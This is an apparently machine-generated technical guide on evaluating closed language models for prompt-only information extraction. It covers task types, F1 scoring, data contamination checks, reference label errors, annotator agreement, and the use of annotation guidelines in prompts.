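# Evaluating a closed language model on structured information extraction with prompts alone

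## Extraction tasks, closed models and the parts of a prompt

Structured information extraction converts running text into records of a fixed form, such as a list of the people named in a news story or the fields of a database entry about a loan. Companies use it to turn contracts and financial filings into data that other software can read, and researchers use it to build knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about linked entities. The older method was to train a model on thousands of hand-labelled sentences. A large language model can attempt the same work from written instructions. Many of the strongest such models are closed, meaning that outsiders can do little more than send them text and read the answers. Evaluating a closed model on extraction therefore means sending it a well-made prompt and comparing its answers with correct ones.

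### Four extraction tasks

Take an invented news sentence: "The University of Michigan hired Ana Ruiz from Rapid Wien on Friday." (Rapid Wien is a football club in Vienna.)

**Named entity recognition** means finding the names in a text and giving each one a type. The survey *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) splits the task into identifying a name's span, the stretch of text that makes up the name, and then typing it. The type comes from a label set, a closed list of allowed types. One widely used label set has four: person, organization, location and miscellaneous. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes the competition that used it, in which sixteen systems looked for names in English and German news text. Miscellaneous covered every name that fit none of the other three types,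 from adjectives like "Italian" to events like the 1000 Lakes Rally.

With those four labels, the correct records for the invented sentence are:

| Span | Type |
|---|---|
| University of Michigan | organization |
| Ana Ruiz | person |
| Rapid Wien | organization |

Records like these are called reference labels. People make them, and an evaluator scores the model's records against them. The annotators follow annotation guidelines, which are needed even for this short sentence. "Friday" gets no record because a day of the week is not a name of any of the four kinds. "Michigan" and "Wien" (German for Vienna) are place names, but each is part of a longer name, and the CoNLL-2003 annotators usually marked only the outermost name. Under different guidelines, "Michigan" could be a fourth record.

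**Relation extraction** means finding pairs of related entities and naming the relation between them. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Relations* (2008) treat a relation as an ordered pair with a type. The invented sentence yields an employment relation with Ana Ruiz first and the University of Michigan second, and reversing them would be wrong. It is less clear whether the sentence also yields a past relation between Ruiz and Rapid Wien. The consortium told its annotators to mark a relation only if the sentence gives explicit evidence for it and every reasonable reading of the sentence includes it. Most readers would take "hired from" to mean that Ruiz used to work for the club, but two careful annotators could disagree.

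The term "relation extraction" also covers several different tasks. In what Xu and colleagues call relation classification, the evaluator supplies both entities and the model only picks the relation. In the triplet version, the model must also find the entities, and in the strict version it must get their types right too. Two scores for "relation extraction" may therefore measure different things.

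**Event extraction** means finding mentions of things that happen, together with who and what took part. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005) define the trigger as the word that most clearly expresses the event, and the arguments as its participants and attributes, such as time and place. "Hired" is the trigger of a start-position event, which has slots for the employee, the employer, the job title, the time and the place. Ana Ruiz, the University of Michigan and Friday fill three of these. The job title and the place stay empty, and Rapid Wien has no slot because this event type records only the new employer. Some evaluations test event detection (finding triggers and their types) separately from event argument extraction.

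**Document-to-JSON extraction** means filling in a form from a whole document. JSON is a plain-text format for named fields and their values, in which a value may itself be a list or a further set of fields. A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and nesting that the output must have. For the invented sentence the result might be:

```
{"employee": "Ana Ruiz",
 "new_employer": "University of Michigan",
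 "former_employer": "Rapid Wien",
 "job_title": null,
 "day": "Friday"}
```

Real schemas are much bigger. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, built test cases that each consist of a PDF, a schema and a JSON record that human annotators filled in. The schemas range from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for companies' financial reports. *ExtractBench* also distinguishes two kinds of error. If the model fills in a field whose reference value is null, meaning that the document does not give the information, that is a hallucination. If it leaves out a field that has a reference value, that is an omission. A valid answer, meaning one that software can parse and that fits the required format, can still contain many errors of both kinds.

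### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring starts from three counts. A true positive (TP) is an extracted item that matches a reference item, a false positive (FP) is an extracted item that matches none, and a false negative (FN) is a reference item the model missed. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of reference items that the model found, TP/(TP + FN). A model that extracts only the name it is most confident about may have perfect precision but very low recall, while one that labels every capitalized word as a name may have perfect recall but very low precision.

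F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2/(1/precision + 1/recall), which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. Putting in the counts gives

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a model returns four records for the invented sentence: University of Michigan as an organization, Ana Ruiz as a person, Rapid Wien as a location and Friday as miscellaneous. The first two are correct, so TP = 2, and the other two are false positives. There is also one false negative, because the reference has a record for Rapid Wien as an organization, which no returned record matches. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 4/7, or about 0.57. Rapid Wien counts as two errors, a wrong record and a missing one, while Friday counts as one. Leaving out Rapid Wien because its type was uncertain would have raised F1 to 4/6.

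The F1 formula does not include true negatives. This suits extraction, because nobody can sensibly count all the stretches of text that a model rightly left alone. But it makes F1 undefined when a single sentence has no names and the model correctly returns an empty list, because all three counts are then zero. The usual remedy is micro-F1, which adds up the counts over all test sentences and all labels before applying the formula once.

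What counts as a match depends on the task. For entities, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder required an exact match with the reference entity. In *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT models on fourteen extraction sub-tasks. They counted a relation triplet as correct only if the relation type and both entity spans were right, and an event argument only if its span and role were right. A triplet has more parts to get wrong than an entity, so an F1 of 0.6 on triplets is not directly comparable to 0.6 on entities. A softer rule may also accept spans that overlap the reference closely enough.

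### What closed access permits

A closed model is a language model that outsiders can use only through its provider's interface, without access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its training data. When Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) wrote *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities*, OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained ChatGPT, and the researchers could not directly fine-tune the model (continue its training on examples of the task). So they tested whether ChatGPT could pick the right answer from a list of candidates they gave it.

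Xu and colleagues write p_θ(Y | X, P) for the probability that a language model with weights θ assigns to an output sequence Y, given an input text X and a prompt P. The model generates Y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training a model for extraction changes θ, but the evaluator of a closed model can change only P: the wording of the instructions, the demonstrations and the schema, if there is one.

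The interface also offers a few settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the supported settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In the thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* on the company's developer forum, a user complained that GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature value when the request left the reasoning level at its default, but GPT-5.5 did not.

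Token probabilities, which would show how close the model came to answering "location" instead of "organization", usually can't be obtained either. Another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the interface's error message for such a request, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though one participant got some probabilities from GPT-5.1. When token probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence, as Li and colleagues did on a scale up to 100, but the stated confidence is also generated text and needs checking like the rest.

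If the test documents or their labels were in a closed model's training data (contamination), the score may partly reflect memorization, and the evaluator cannot inspect that data to check.

Despite these limits, prompt-only evaluation became common in 2023, because many researchers wanted to test ChatGPT and could do so by prompting it. It also took little work to set up. Each team competing in CoNLL-2003 had to build a system that could learn from the 14,987 labelled English sentences the organizers supplied for training. To prompt a model that already follows instructions, a researcher needs only a test set, a page of prompt text and money for the provider's fees. By October of that year, *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) listed a series of such studies covering entities, relations and events. Some were zero-shot, with no worked examples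 in the prompt, and others were few-shot, with a handful. These studies report prompt-only scores, meaning scores of an unmodified model with no fine-tuning on the task. If the evaluator pays the provider to fine-tune a closed model, the resulting score is not prompt-only.

### The five parts of an extraction prompt

Han and colleagues built all their prompts from the same five elements. The task instruction describes the extraction task. The candidate labels are the types that the model may assign. The output format description specifies the form of the answer so that a program can extract the records. The demonstrations are example inputs with their correct outputs, and a zero-shot prompt omits them. One demonstration for the CoNLL-2003 data was a line of football results, "Rapid Wien 5 0 5 0 3 3 5", with the club as its only organization. The input text comes last.

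A complete prompt for the invented sentence, with the five parts in that order, could look like this:

```
Find every named entity in the last sentence below and give its type.

Use only these types: person, organization, location, miscellaneous.

Write the result as a JSON list. Each item has two fields: "text", the name
exactly as it stands in the sentence, and "type". If there is no named
entity, write [].

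Example sentence: Lena Ortiz of Siemens flew to Lisbon for the World Cup.
Records: [{"text": "Lena Ortiz", "type": "person"},
          {"text": "Siemens", "type": "organization"},
          {"text": "Lisbon", "type": "location"},
          {"text": "World Cup", "type": "miscellaneous"}]

Example sentence: The match ended without a goal.
Records: []

Sentence: The University of Michigan hired Ana Ruiz from Rapid Wien on Friday.
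Records:
```

A fully correct answer is a list of three items, one for each row of the table of reference records. The prompt names the labels without defining them. It does not rule out "Michigan" as a separate location or specify whether "The" belongs to the university's name. The second demonstration shows that an empty list is an acceptable answer.

Not every study keeps the parts separate. For event detection, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a task description, a list of 33 event types and the input, with no demonstrations. They supplied the sentence as a list of words and asked for each trigger's position in that list. The position identifies which occurrence the model means when a word appears twice, which the JSON format above cannot do. In document-to-JSON extraction, the schema serves as both the candidate labels and the format description, since it names the fields and fixes their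 form. The prompts in *LLMStructBench* (2026), for example, consist of a message, one example pair, a schema and the instruction to return a single JSON object that conforms to it.

### With and without a label set

The candidate labels are the part of the prompt whose removal changes the task itself. Li and colleagues tested the model in two settings. In Standard-IE, the prompt contains the label set and the model chooses from it. In OpenIE, the prompt contains no candidate labels, and the model has to come up with its own types from the task description and the text.

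To move the invented example into the open setting, an evaluator would delete the second paragraph of the prompt. They would also have to remove the first demonstration, or at least its types, because it shows all four labels. A model might then describe Ana Ruiz as a coach and Rapid Wien as a football club. Neither type matches the reference, though "football club" is arguably more informative than "organization".

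The two settings need different scoring methods. With a given label set, a program can compare the model's records with the reference labels and compute F1. For the open setting, Li and colleagues had three domain experts vote on whether each prediction was reasonable, without requiring it to agree with the reference. This test is much more lenient, and it mostly measures precision, because the experts judge only what the model produced and don't count the names it missed. Scores from the two settings are therefore not comparable. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can fill an existing database needs the given-label setting, because the database already has its types. The open setting suits someone exploring a collection of texts who has not yet decided what the types should be.

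### The order of steps

An evaluation in the given-label setting runs roughly as follows.

1. Choose the test documents and check their reference labels. Set aside a separate development set for trying out prompts, so that the test set stays unused until the end.
2. Write the task instruction and the label definitions, which say what each label covers and leaves out.
3. Choose the demonstrations, from documents outside the test set.
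4. Fix the output format and write the program that parses the answers. Some providers offer a structured output mode, a setting that makes the answer conform to a schema.
5. Settle the scoring rule, including whether a span must equal the reference span (strict match) or only overlap it closely enough (soft match). It is best to do this before seeing any test answers.
6. Vary the prompt on the development set, to learn how far the score moves when only the wording or the demonstrations change.
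7. Run the model on the test set with recorded settings, more than once if the budget allows. Han and colleagues sent every test item as a separate request, so that earlier exchanges could not influence later answers.
8. Interpret the score, with the prompt, the labels and possible contamination in view.

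## Choosing test documents and checking their labels

An evaluator can take the test documents from a public benchmark or collect and label new ones. A public benchmark is the right choice for comparing a model with earlier systems. CoNLL-2003, for example, comes with reference labels, annotation guidelines and more than twenty years of published scores. New documents take days or weeks to label, and nobody else has a score on them. But they are better for predicting how the model will do on the job, because they can match the documents the evaluator cares about, which for a bank or a hospital will differ from CoNLL-2003's 1996 newswire. They also reduce the risk that the model has trained on the test data, and they let the evaluator control the quality of the labels, which is poor in several well-known benchmarks.

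### Development and test documents

The evaluator has to divide the documents between the development set and the test set, because a prompt tuned on the test documents gets an inflated score. Assigning whole documents to one set or the other is safer than shuffling sentences between them. Two sentences from one article share names and house style, so tuning a prompt on the first gives it some help with the second. Forms have the same problem, so all invoices from one supplier should go in the same set.

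Public benchmarks usually come split into training, development and test parts. The split gives less protection against contaminated results with a closed model, which may have trained on any of the parts. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) argue in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that an experiment is worthless if the model trained on the test labels. If it trained only on the training and development labels, they consider a comparison with systems that also learned from those labels still fair, but the result can't be called zero-shot or few-shot.

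### How test data reaches a closed model

Sainz and colleagues distinguish three things a model may have seen: the annotation guidelines, the raw text and the labels. Guidelines are often on the web even when the dataset requires a licence, as with the ACE data from 2005. Raw text is a concern with any dataset built from Wikipedia, where the links in the page markup already show where many names begin and end. Exposure to the labels distorts an evaluation the most. When they asked ChatGPT for the first records of the CoNLL-2003 training data, it returned the opening sentence, about the EU rejecting a German call to boycott British lamb, word by word with its labels. People had uploaded the dataset to the code-sharing site GitHub several times.

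The following year a workshop invited researchers to submit such evidence to a public database. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 entries and lists CoNLL-2003 among the datasets for GPT-3.5. The entries vary a lot in strength, since any report above 0% contamination counts.

Evaluating a closed model can expose test data to its provider. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by October 2023. In 90 of them, researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on conversations, rather than the API, whose terms by then did not. They had submitted about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. The tally included ten text extraction datasets, seven of which had been submitted almost in full. Most samples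 came with task instructions but no labels, though some researchers did include labels, for instance in few-shot prompts. This does not prove that OpenAI trained on the material, but an evaluator should read the provider's current data policy before sending anything.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the safeguard it gets past. A private test set stops only the direct kind, in which the test items themselves reach the training data. If a company privately labels the published annual reports of 200 firms, the labels are safe, but the reports are probably in the model's training data. This matters less for extraction than for question answering, because the answer is in the prompt. However, the model may still fill in a missing field from memory, which raises or lowers its score depending on whether the reference has a value there. The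 paper also counts familiar patterns as contamination if they let the model skip the skill under test. But if the evaluation is meant to predict performance on real invoices that will look just as familiar as the test invoices, familiarity does not distort the prediction.

### What outsiders can check

A researcher can search a public training corpus for the test documents. With a closed model, the only evidence of whether it was trained on them is its behaviour and whatever the developer discloses.

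A completion probe gives the model the start of a benchmark sentence and asks for the rest, or names a dataset and asks for its first records. A close reproduction is good evidence that the model trained on the data, but failure to reproduce it is very weak evidence that it didn't. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some providers filter out answers that repeat training text, and that training on a dataset can raise a model's score without enabling it to recite the data. For closed models, then, Angulo and colleagues think the truthful entry under contamination is often "unknown". Even a positive result doesn't show how many points contamination added to the score, a limit of detection methods that *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) also notes.

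A perturbation test changes the documents and compares the scores. The evaluator might replace every real name with an invented one of the same type, update the reference labels and run the same prompt on both versions. *MemoReason* (2026) used this method on documents with reasoning questions. On questions whose answers change with the names, all nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, and every drop was statistically significant. In entity extraction, scores can also drop for a model that has never seen the test set, because knowing that Rapid Wien is a football club helps it label the name as an organization. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding on the changes before scoring, reporting both scores with intervals, and treating a gap larger than chance as evidence but not proof.

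Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, instead replaced the names of the four CoNLL-2003 entity types with the letters A to D. They concluded that the open models they tested were not merely recalling pairs of names and labels. This seems to me a weak test when the prompt explains the letters, because a model that remembers "EU" as an organization only has to look up which letter means organization.

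The best check is to use documents that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of tasks built from biomedical papers, lists the cutoffs that developers publish, which are June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. All its papers became public after June 2026. It dated each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which removed 95 candidates that had appeared earlier as preprints. Extraction documents need the same care, because news stories reuse press releases and annual reports repeat paragraphs from the previous year.

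A published cutoff may also not cover all of a model's training data. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the main training data of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra stops in September 2025, but the data for its later training stages runs to May 2026. *Harness or Model?* (2026) therefore took the latest cutoff among its models and added 30 days. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't work. In that study, DeepSeek's model gave three different dates spanning a year. Someone testing Claude Opus 5.5 in early December 2026 can use text from a period of about five months, and the test set will stop being clean when a newer model arrives.

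Using documents from after the model's training cutoff rules out memorized text and labels, though the model may still know the annotation guidelines. Comparing scores on older and newer documents does not show how much contamination inflated the older score, because the two groups may also differ in difficulty. For this reason, *SGAnalog* (2026), a circuit design benchmark with dated tasks, cautions against treating its own comparison as a measure of contamination.

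To keep a new test set out of training data, the evaluator can encrypt any published copy, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) describes another precaution, adding a canary string to the files. This is a unique piece of text that lets a developer find the files and exclude them from training, but it works only if the developer searches for it.

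### Errors in the reference labels

Benchmark labels come from people working quickly, sometimes from crowd workers with little training. Several groups have relabelled well-known extraction datasets. *CleanCoNLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) revised the English part of CoNLL-2003. *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) rechecked the hardest examples of TACRED, which has 106,264 sentences, each with one marked pair of entities. *Re-TACRED* (Stoica, Platanios and Poczos, 2021) relabelled all of TACRED. *Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) did the same for DocRED, which asks for all relations in a Wikipedia passage.

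| Dataset | Relabelled by | What they found | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | Rücker and Akbik | 7.0% of labels changed, 9.4% in the test part | about 0.94 to 0.97 for the two best systems |
| TACRED, hardest examples | Alt and colleagues | 49.9% of those in the test part changed | 0.62 to 0.70, average of 49 systems |
| TACRED, all | Stoica and colleagues | 23.9% of labels wrong | up 0.14 on average |
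| DocRED | Tan and colleagues | 12.5 relations per document before, 28 to 35 after | up about 0.13 |

The CoNLL-2003 errors include "William Hill", the betting company, labelled as a person. Rücker and Akbik also checked 100 apparent mistakes by a good system on the original data, and judged that in 47 of them the system was right and the label wrong. On their corrected data this fell to 6. The same two people did the relabelling and the judging, which they admit is not ideal.

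A quick quality check can be a poor guide to how accurate a dataset's labels are, as TACRED's history shows. Its creators verified 300 random examples and found 93.3% correct. Alt and colleagues rechecked the examples that 49 systems had the most trouble with and changed half the labels. They also changed 8.9% of the labels on examples that nearly all the systems got right. Stoica and colleagues also merged some relations that their annotators could not tell apart, such as an organization's parent and a body the organization belongs to, so part of their gain may come from an easier label set.

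All these scores come from systems trained on labelled data, and for CoNLL-2003 and DocRED the researchers also retrained the systems on the corrected labels. Evidence on prompted models is thinner. One example from outside extraction is *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which covers translating sentences into logic. About 42% of the checked items had errors, and language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher on the corrected versions.

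*LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* (Goh and Mueller, 2025) describes wrong or inconsistent labels in public document-to-JSON extraction sets covering financial news, leases and personal data. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells tools for finding such errors. They found these errors with the company's own tool and published no error rates, but the examples are still worth a look for anyone planning to use those sets. Their corrected financial set drops five ambiguous fields and merges two others, which makes it cleaner but also easier. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), random samples of the 5,000 text records suggested an error rate of about 3% after human labelling and a check by a language model.

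Label errors can affect comparisons between models as well as absolute scores. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), whose reference labels come from a single expert, makes the common and reasonable argument that absolute scores need caution but comparisons suffer less because all models face the same labels. However, Stoica and colleagues found that correcting TACRED changed some systems' scores more than others, so a small lead on a noisy benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better. Where a corrected version of a benchmark exists, the best practice is to report scores on both versions.

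### How missing labels punish correct answers

Annotators miss relations more easily than they invent them, and missing labels can lower a model's measured precision while leaving its recall about the same. If the test documents contain 100 relations and a model returns 100 records, 90 of them correct, its true precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. If the annotators recorded only 80 of those relations, missing 20 at random, about 72 of the model's 90 correct records match a reference label. The other 18 count as false positives, together with the 10 real mistakes, and the 8 recorded relations that the model missed are false negatives. Measured precision is then about 0.72, recall is still about 0.90, and F1 is about 0.80.

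F1 = 2 × 72 / (2 × 72 + 28 + 8) = 144/180 = 0.80

Recall is still 72/80 = 0.90, while precision has fallen to 0.72. Even a perfect model, returning all 100 relations and nothing else, would get an F1 of only 160/180, or 0.89, because the labels include only 80 of those relations.

DocRED is a much worse case. Its annotators only reviewed candidate relations from a knowledge base and an older extraction model, and threw out the wrong ones. In a passage about a Taylor Swift song with two producers, Max Martin and Shellback, they recorded only Martin. The development set has 12.3 relations per document in the original labels and 34.6 in the corrected version. If the corrected list were perfect, a model that returned exactly that list would score about 0.52 on the original labels. A trained system reached 0.64, presumably because it had learned from the training data which relations the annotators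 tended to leave out. A prompted model doesn't get that training, so missing labels lower its score more.

Not every unmatched record is a missing label. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) examined 104 apparent false positives from a language model labelling biomedical concepts and found that the text supported 17.3% of them. The rest were errors, mostly from reading too much into a passage. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), human annotators marked 682 names in one English dataset and a GPT model marked 1,262, many of them apparently not names. Even if the model had found every human-marked name, its precision would have been only 54%. Reading a sample of the unmatched records is the only way to tell which problem a dataset has.

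Labels are probably worse in languages with fewer resources. In *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages*, Ehsan and Solorio (2026) estimate that the training split of an Urdu dataset is missing about a fifth of its entity labels. They got this estimate by labeling every further occurrence of known names without checking the context, so it may be too high.

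### What agreement between annotators means

The usual evidence for good labels is that two people, working separately, produced the same ones. Raw agreement looks impressive when one label dominates, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two annotators decide whether sentences express a relation, each answers "no relation" 80% of the time, and they agree on 85% of sentences. Their expected chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so κ = 0.17/0.32 = 0.53. TACRED's crowd workers had a Fleiss' kappa (a variant for more than two annotators) of 0.54 on data with a similar share of "no relation". Stoica and colleagues reached 0.77.

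Kappa requires a fixed list of items to label, and there is no such list when annotators choose their own spans. The simple alternative is to treat one annotator's records as the reference and compute the other's F1 against them. Swapping the annotators' roles gives the same F1, because it only exchanges false positives with false negatives.

A model can score higher than this number, although people often treat it as the maximum. If a third person settles the disagreements, the final labels can be better than either annotator's, and a model may match them more closely than the annotators matched each other. High agreement also doesn't guarantee good labels, since two people reviewing the same list of suggestions can agree perfectly and both miss Shellback.

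Low agreement can mean several answers are defensible. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), reviewers judged span labels from tasks such as marking propaganda. They accepted 45.3% of a sample of human labels and 49.5% of the language models' labels. The model labels they accepted overlapped with the human ones by only 24%, so even a good model would score low against the human labels.

Agreement between annotators helps in judging a model's score. If two careful people following the same guidelines get an F1 of 0.85 against each other, a model that gets 0.85 against one of them is doing about as well as the other person. A score far above that needs explaining, and contamination is one possible explanation.

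### A labelling procedure

1. Sample the documents at random from the collection that the system will have to process. Keep those with nothing to extract, and record when each first became public. The number needed depends on how wide an error bar is tolerable. Then assign whole documents to the development and test sets.
2. Write the guidelines and try them on development documents. Alt and colleagues trained their annotators on 500 sentences first. Rücker and Akbik's two annotators agreed on only 79.3% of disputed spans in their first round, and refined the guidelines afterwards.
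3. Have two people label every test document separately, without seeing any model's output. If the budget forces the use of a model as a second reader, it should not be one of the models under test. Singh and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check their labels and then ranked it among the contestants, which may have favoured it. Models also differ as reviewers: in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B rejected 52 of 71 sentences with person labels that the human annotators had approved.
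4. Measure agreement for each type before the annotators discuss anything. A type with low agreement often has a bad definition, and fixing it may mean relabelling that type.
5. Let a third person settle the disagreements. Some cases have no single right answer, such as whether "Atlanta" in "the flight to Atlanta" is a city or an airport. Mark these, so that the scoring can accept both.
6. Freeze the labels, the guidelines and the split under a version number before running any model on the test set.

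Errors will still turn up after the freeze. For *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (2025), two medical students reviewed a sample of the disagreements between the best models and the reference labels, and judged whether the model was wrong, partly right or right. Such an audit is useful, but it misses cases where the model and the reference give the same wrong answer, so its corrections can only raise that model's score. A fairer audit covers the disagreements of all the models and a random sample of items on which they agree with the reference, and the reviewers aren't told the source of each answer. The evaluator then puts the corrections into a new version of the test set and rescores every model on it.

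## Writing the task description and label definitions

The sample prompt for the sentence about Ana Ruiz names four entity types but defines none of them. The word "organization" alone doesn't make clear whether a football club counts. In CoNLL-2003 it does, even when the club shares its name with a city. For example, the reference label for Cambridge in the league-table line "Cambridge 22 13 3" is organization. Nationalities do not count as organizations, although they are also groups of people, and words like "Italian" are labeled miscellaneous. *GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero et al., 2023) points out that the ACE annotators marked pronouns as persons and the CoNLL-2003 annotators did not, so a model that returns "she" as a person is correct on ACE but wrong on CoNLL-2003.

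A model trained on labelled sentences learns such conventions from them, but a prompted model needs them in the prompt unless it already learned them from its training data. If the prompt contains only label names, the score partly measures how well the model guesses the annotators' decisions. That score can be useful, for instance when evaluating a tool whose users will type only a few label names. But to measure how well a model extracts records, an evaluator should give it the annotators' rules, as definitions or demonstrations.

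### One definition for the running example

The imagined model from the F1 calculation returned four records. It got the university and Ana Ruiz right, called Rapid Wien a location and called Friday miscellaneous, for an F1 of 4/7. Suppose the prompt now includes this definition:

```
organization: a named company, institution, public body, sports club or other
group. Include a team that is named after its city. Leave out nationalities
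("Italian"), which are miscellaneous. Give the full name without a leading
"the", and do not list a place name inside it separately.
```

If the model applies the second sentence to Rapid Wien, there are three true positives, one false positive (Friday) and no false negatives. F1 rises to 6/(6 + 1) = 6/7, about 0.86. Excluding days and dates in the definition of miscellaneous would address the false positive.

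Whether a label definition says which words belong in the span also affects the score. Han and colleagues found "The University of Michigan" in the GPT models' answers where the annotators had marked "University of Michigan", and "2021 PGA Europro Tour" where the reference omitted the year. Strict match penalizes each of these as much as a wrong type, and someone reading only the prompt could not have known which version was right.

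### Tests of guidelines in prompts

Early attempts to prompt models with definitions went badly. In one study, GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of only about 0.20 on texts about music and politics when given definitions of the entity types. Sainz and colleagues responded by fine-tuning the open model Code-LLaMA to use guidelines. They trained it on twelve extraction datasets and wrote each label as Python code containing its definition and a few example names. On datasets outside the training set, the average F1 was 0.55, against 0.42 for the same model trained without guidelines. On the training datasets, the guidelines made no difference (0.73 either way), since both models had learned the conventions from labelled data.

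The biggest gains came on labels with misleading names. One dataset's "media" type includes fictional characters and languages as well as films and books, and its F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.69. F1 on "trailer", which means a film preview in that dataset, rose from 0 to 0.76. Removing the example names lowered the overall average from 0.55 to 0.50.

Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues (2024), in *Show Less, Instruct More*, found smaller gains with a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. They had GPT-3.5 write a definition and some guidelines for each label from three labelled examples. With these, F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.54 on seven standard test sets, and from 0.40 to 0.45 on financial documents whose entity types were new to the model. They also report scores for two versions of an older model, UniNER. The version trained with definitions in place of label names scored 0.45, against 0.53 for the version trained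 with names. The definitions were short and varied from one example to the next, so this is weak evidence against definitions, but it is a reason to keep the label name next to the definition.

Both research groups trained their models to follow guidelines, which an evaluator of a closed model does not do. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model without further training. They hypothesised that putting the human annotators' guidelines in the prompt improves the labels, that models which reason at length before answering use the guidelines better, and that a model can improve the guidelines from a handful of labelled documents. They tested the models on 100 abstracts from each of three biomedical datasets and scored the labels by strict match on span and type.

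| Dataset | Model | Bare prompt | With guidelines | With refined guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | Gemini | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| | Gemini | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
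| | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Guidelines helped in all nine comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.27. The gains on NCBI Disease were far larger than the rest, probably because of its label set. BC5CDR has only two types, chemical and disease, and most people would label them much as the annotators did. NCBI Disease splits disease mentions into specific diseases, disease classes, composite mentions and modifiers. In "Diastrophic dysplasia is an autosomal recessive disease", the first two words are a specific disease and the last three are a class. More than a quarter of the reference labels are modifiers, which are disease names that modify another noun. The guidelines also list things to leave out, such as general words like "syndrome" and processes like tumorigenesis. With these guidelines in the prompt, GPT-5's precision rose from 0.45 to 0.78 and its recall from 0.48 to 0.68.

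The evidence for the second hypothesis is mixed. With guidelines in the prompt, the reasoning version of each model (for GPT-5, high instead of low reasoning effort) always scored higher than the other version, by 0.09 on average. But reasoning also helped without guidelines, by 0.06 on average in the researchers' preliminary runs. So most of the advantage seems to be a general benefit of reasoning, and only a small part seems specific to applying written rules.

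Models given annotation guidelines still score below the level of agreement between human annotators. On NCBI Disease, that agreement was about 0.875, well above GPT-5's best score. In *Universal NER v2*, where models also had the annotation guidelines, the best of three models averaged an F1 of 0.50 over 19 datasets in many languages, compared with 0.74 between human annotators.

### Where definitions come from

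The best source for the task description and label definitions is the annotators' own guidelines, if they are public. These can be long, so Zhan and colleagues had a language model condense the CoNLL-2003 guidelines into short definitions. They had no guidelines for the biomedical dataset GENIA, so they asked a model to write standard definitions. Such definitions are of doubtful value, because a standard definition of "protein" contains little that a strong model does not already know and leaves out what the GENIA annotators decided about unclear cases. Where guidelines were missing, Sainz and colleagues had human experts write them after studying labelled development documents, which captures the annotators' decisions.

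Even good guidelines have gaps, and human annotation projects usually revise theirs after a pilot round. Kim and colleagues imitated this with a model, in a process they call moderation:

1. The model labels ten development documents with the current guidelines.
2. A program compares its labels with the reference and groups the errors by kind, such as "disease class missed altogether". The largest group goes forward.
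3. The model compares these errors with cases it got right, proposes an explanation, and turns the explanation into one general rule with an exception clause.
4. The model inserts the rule into the guidelines. The loop repeats until F1 on the ten documents reaches 0.9 or stops improving.

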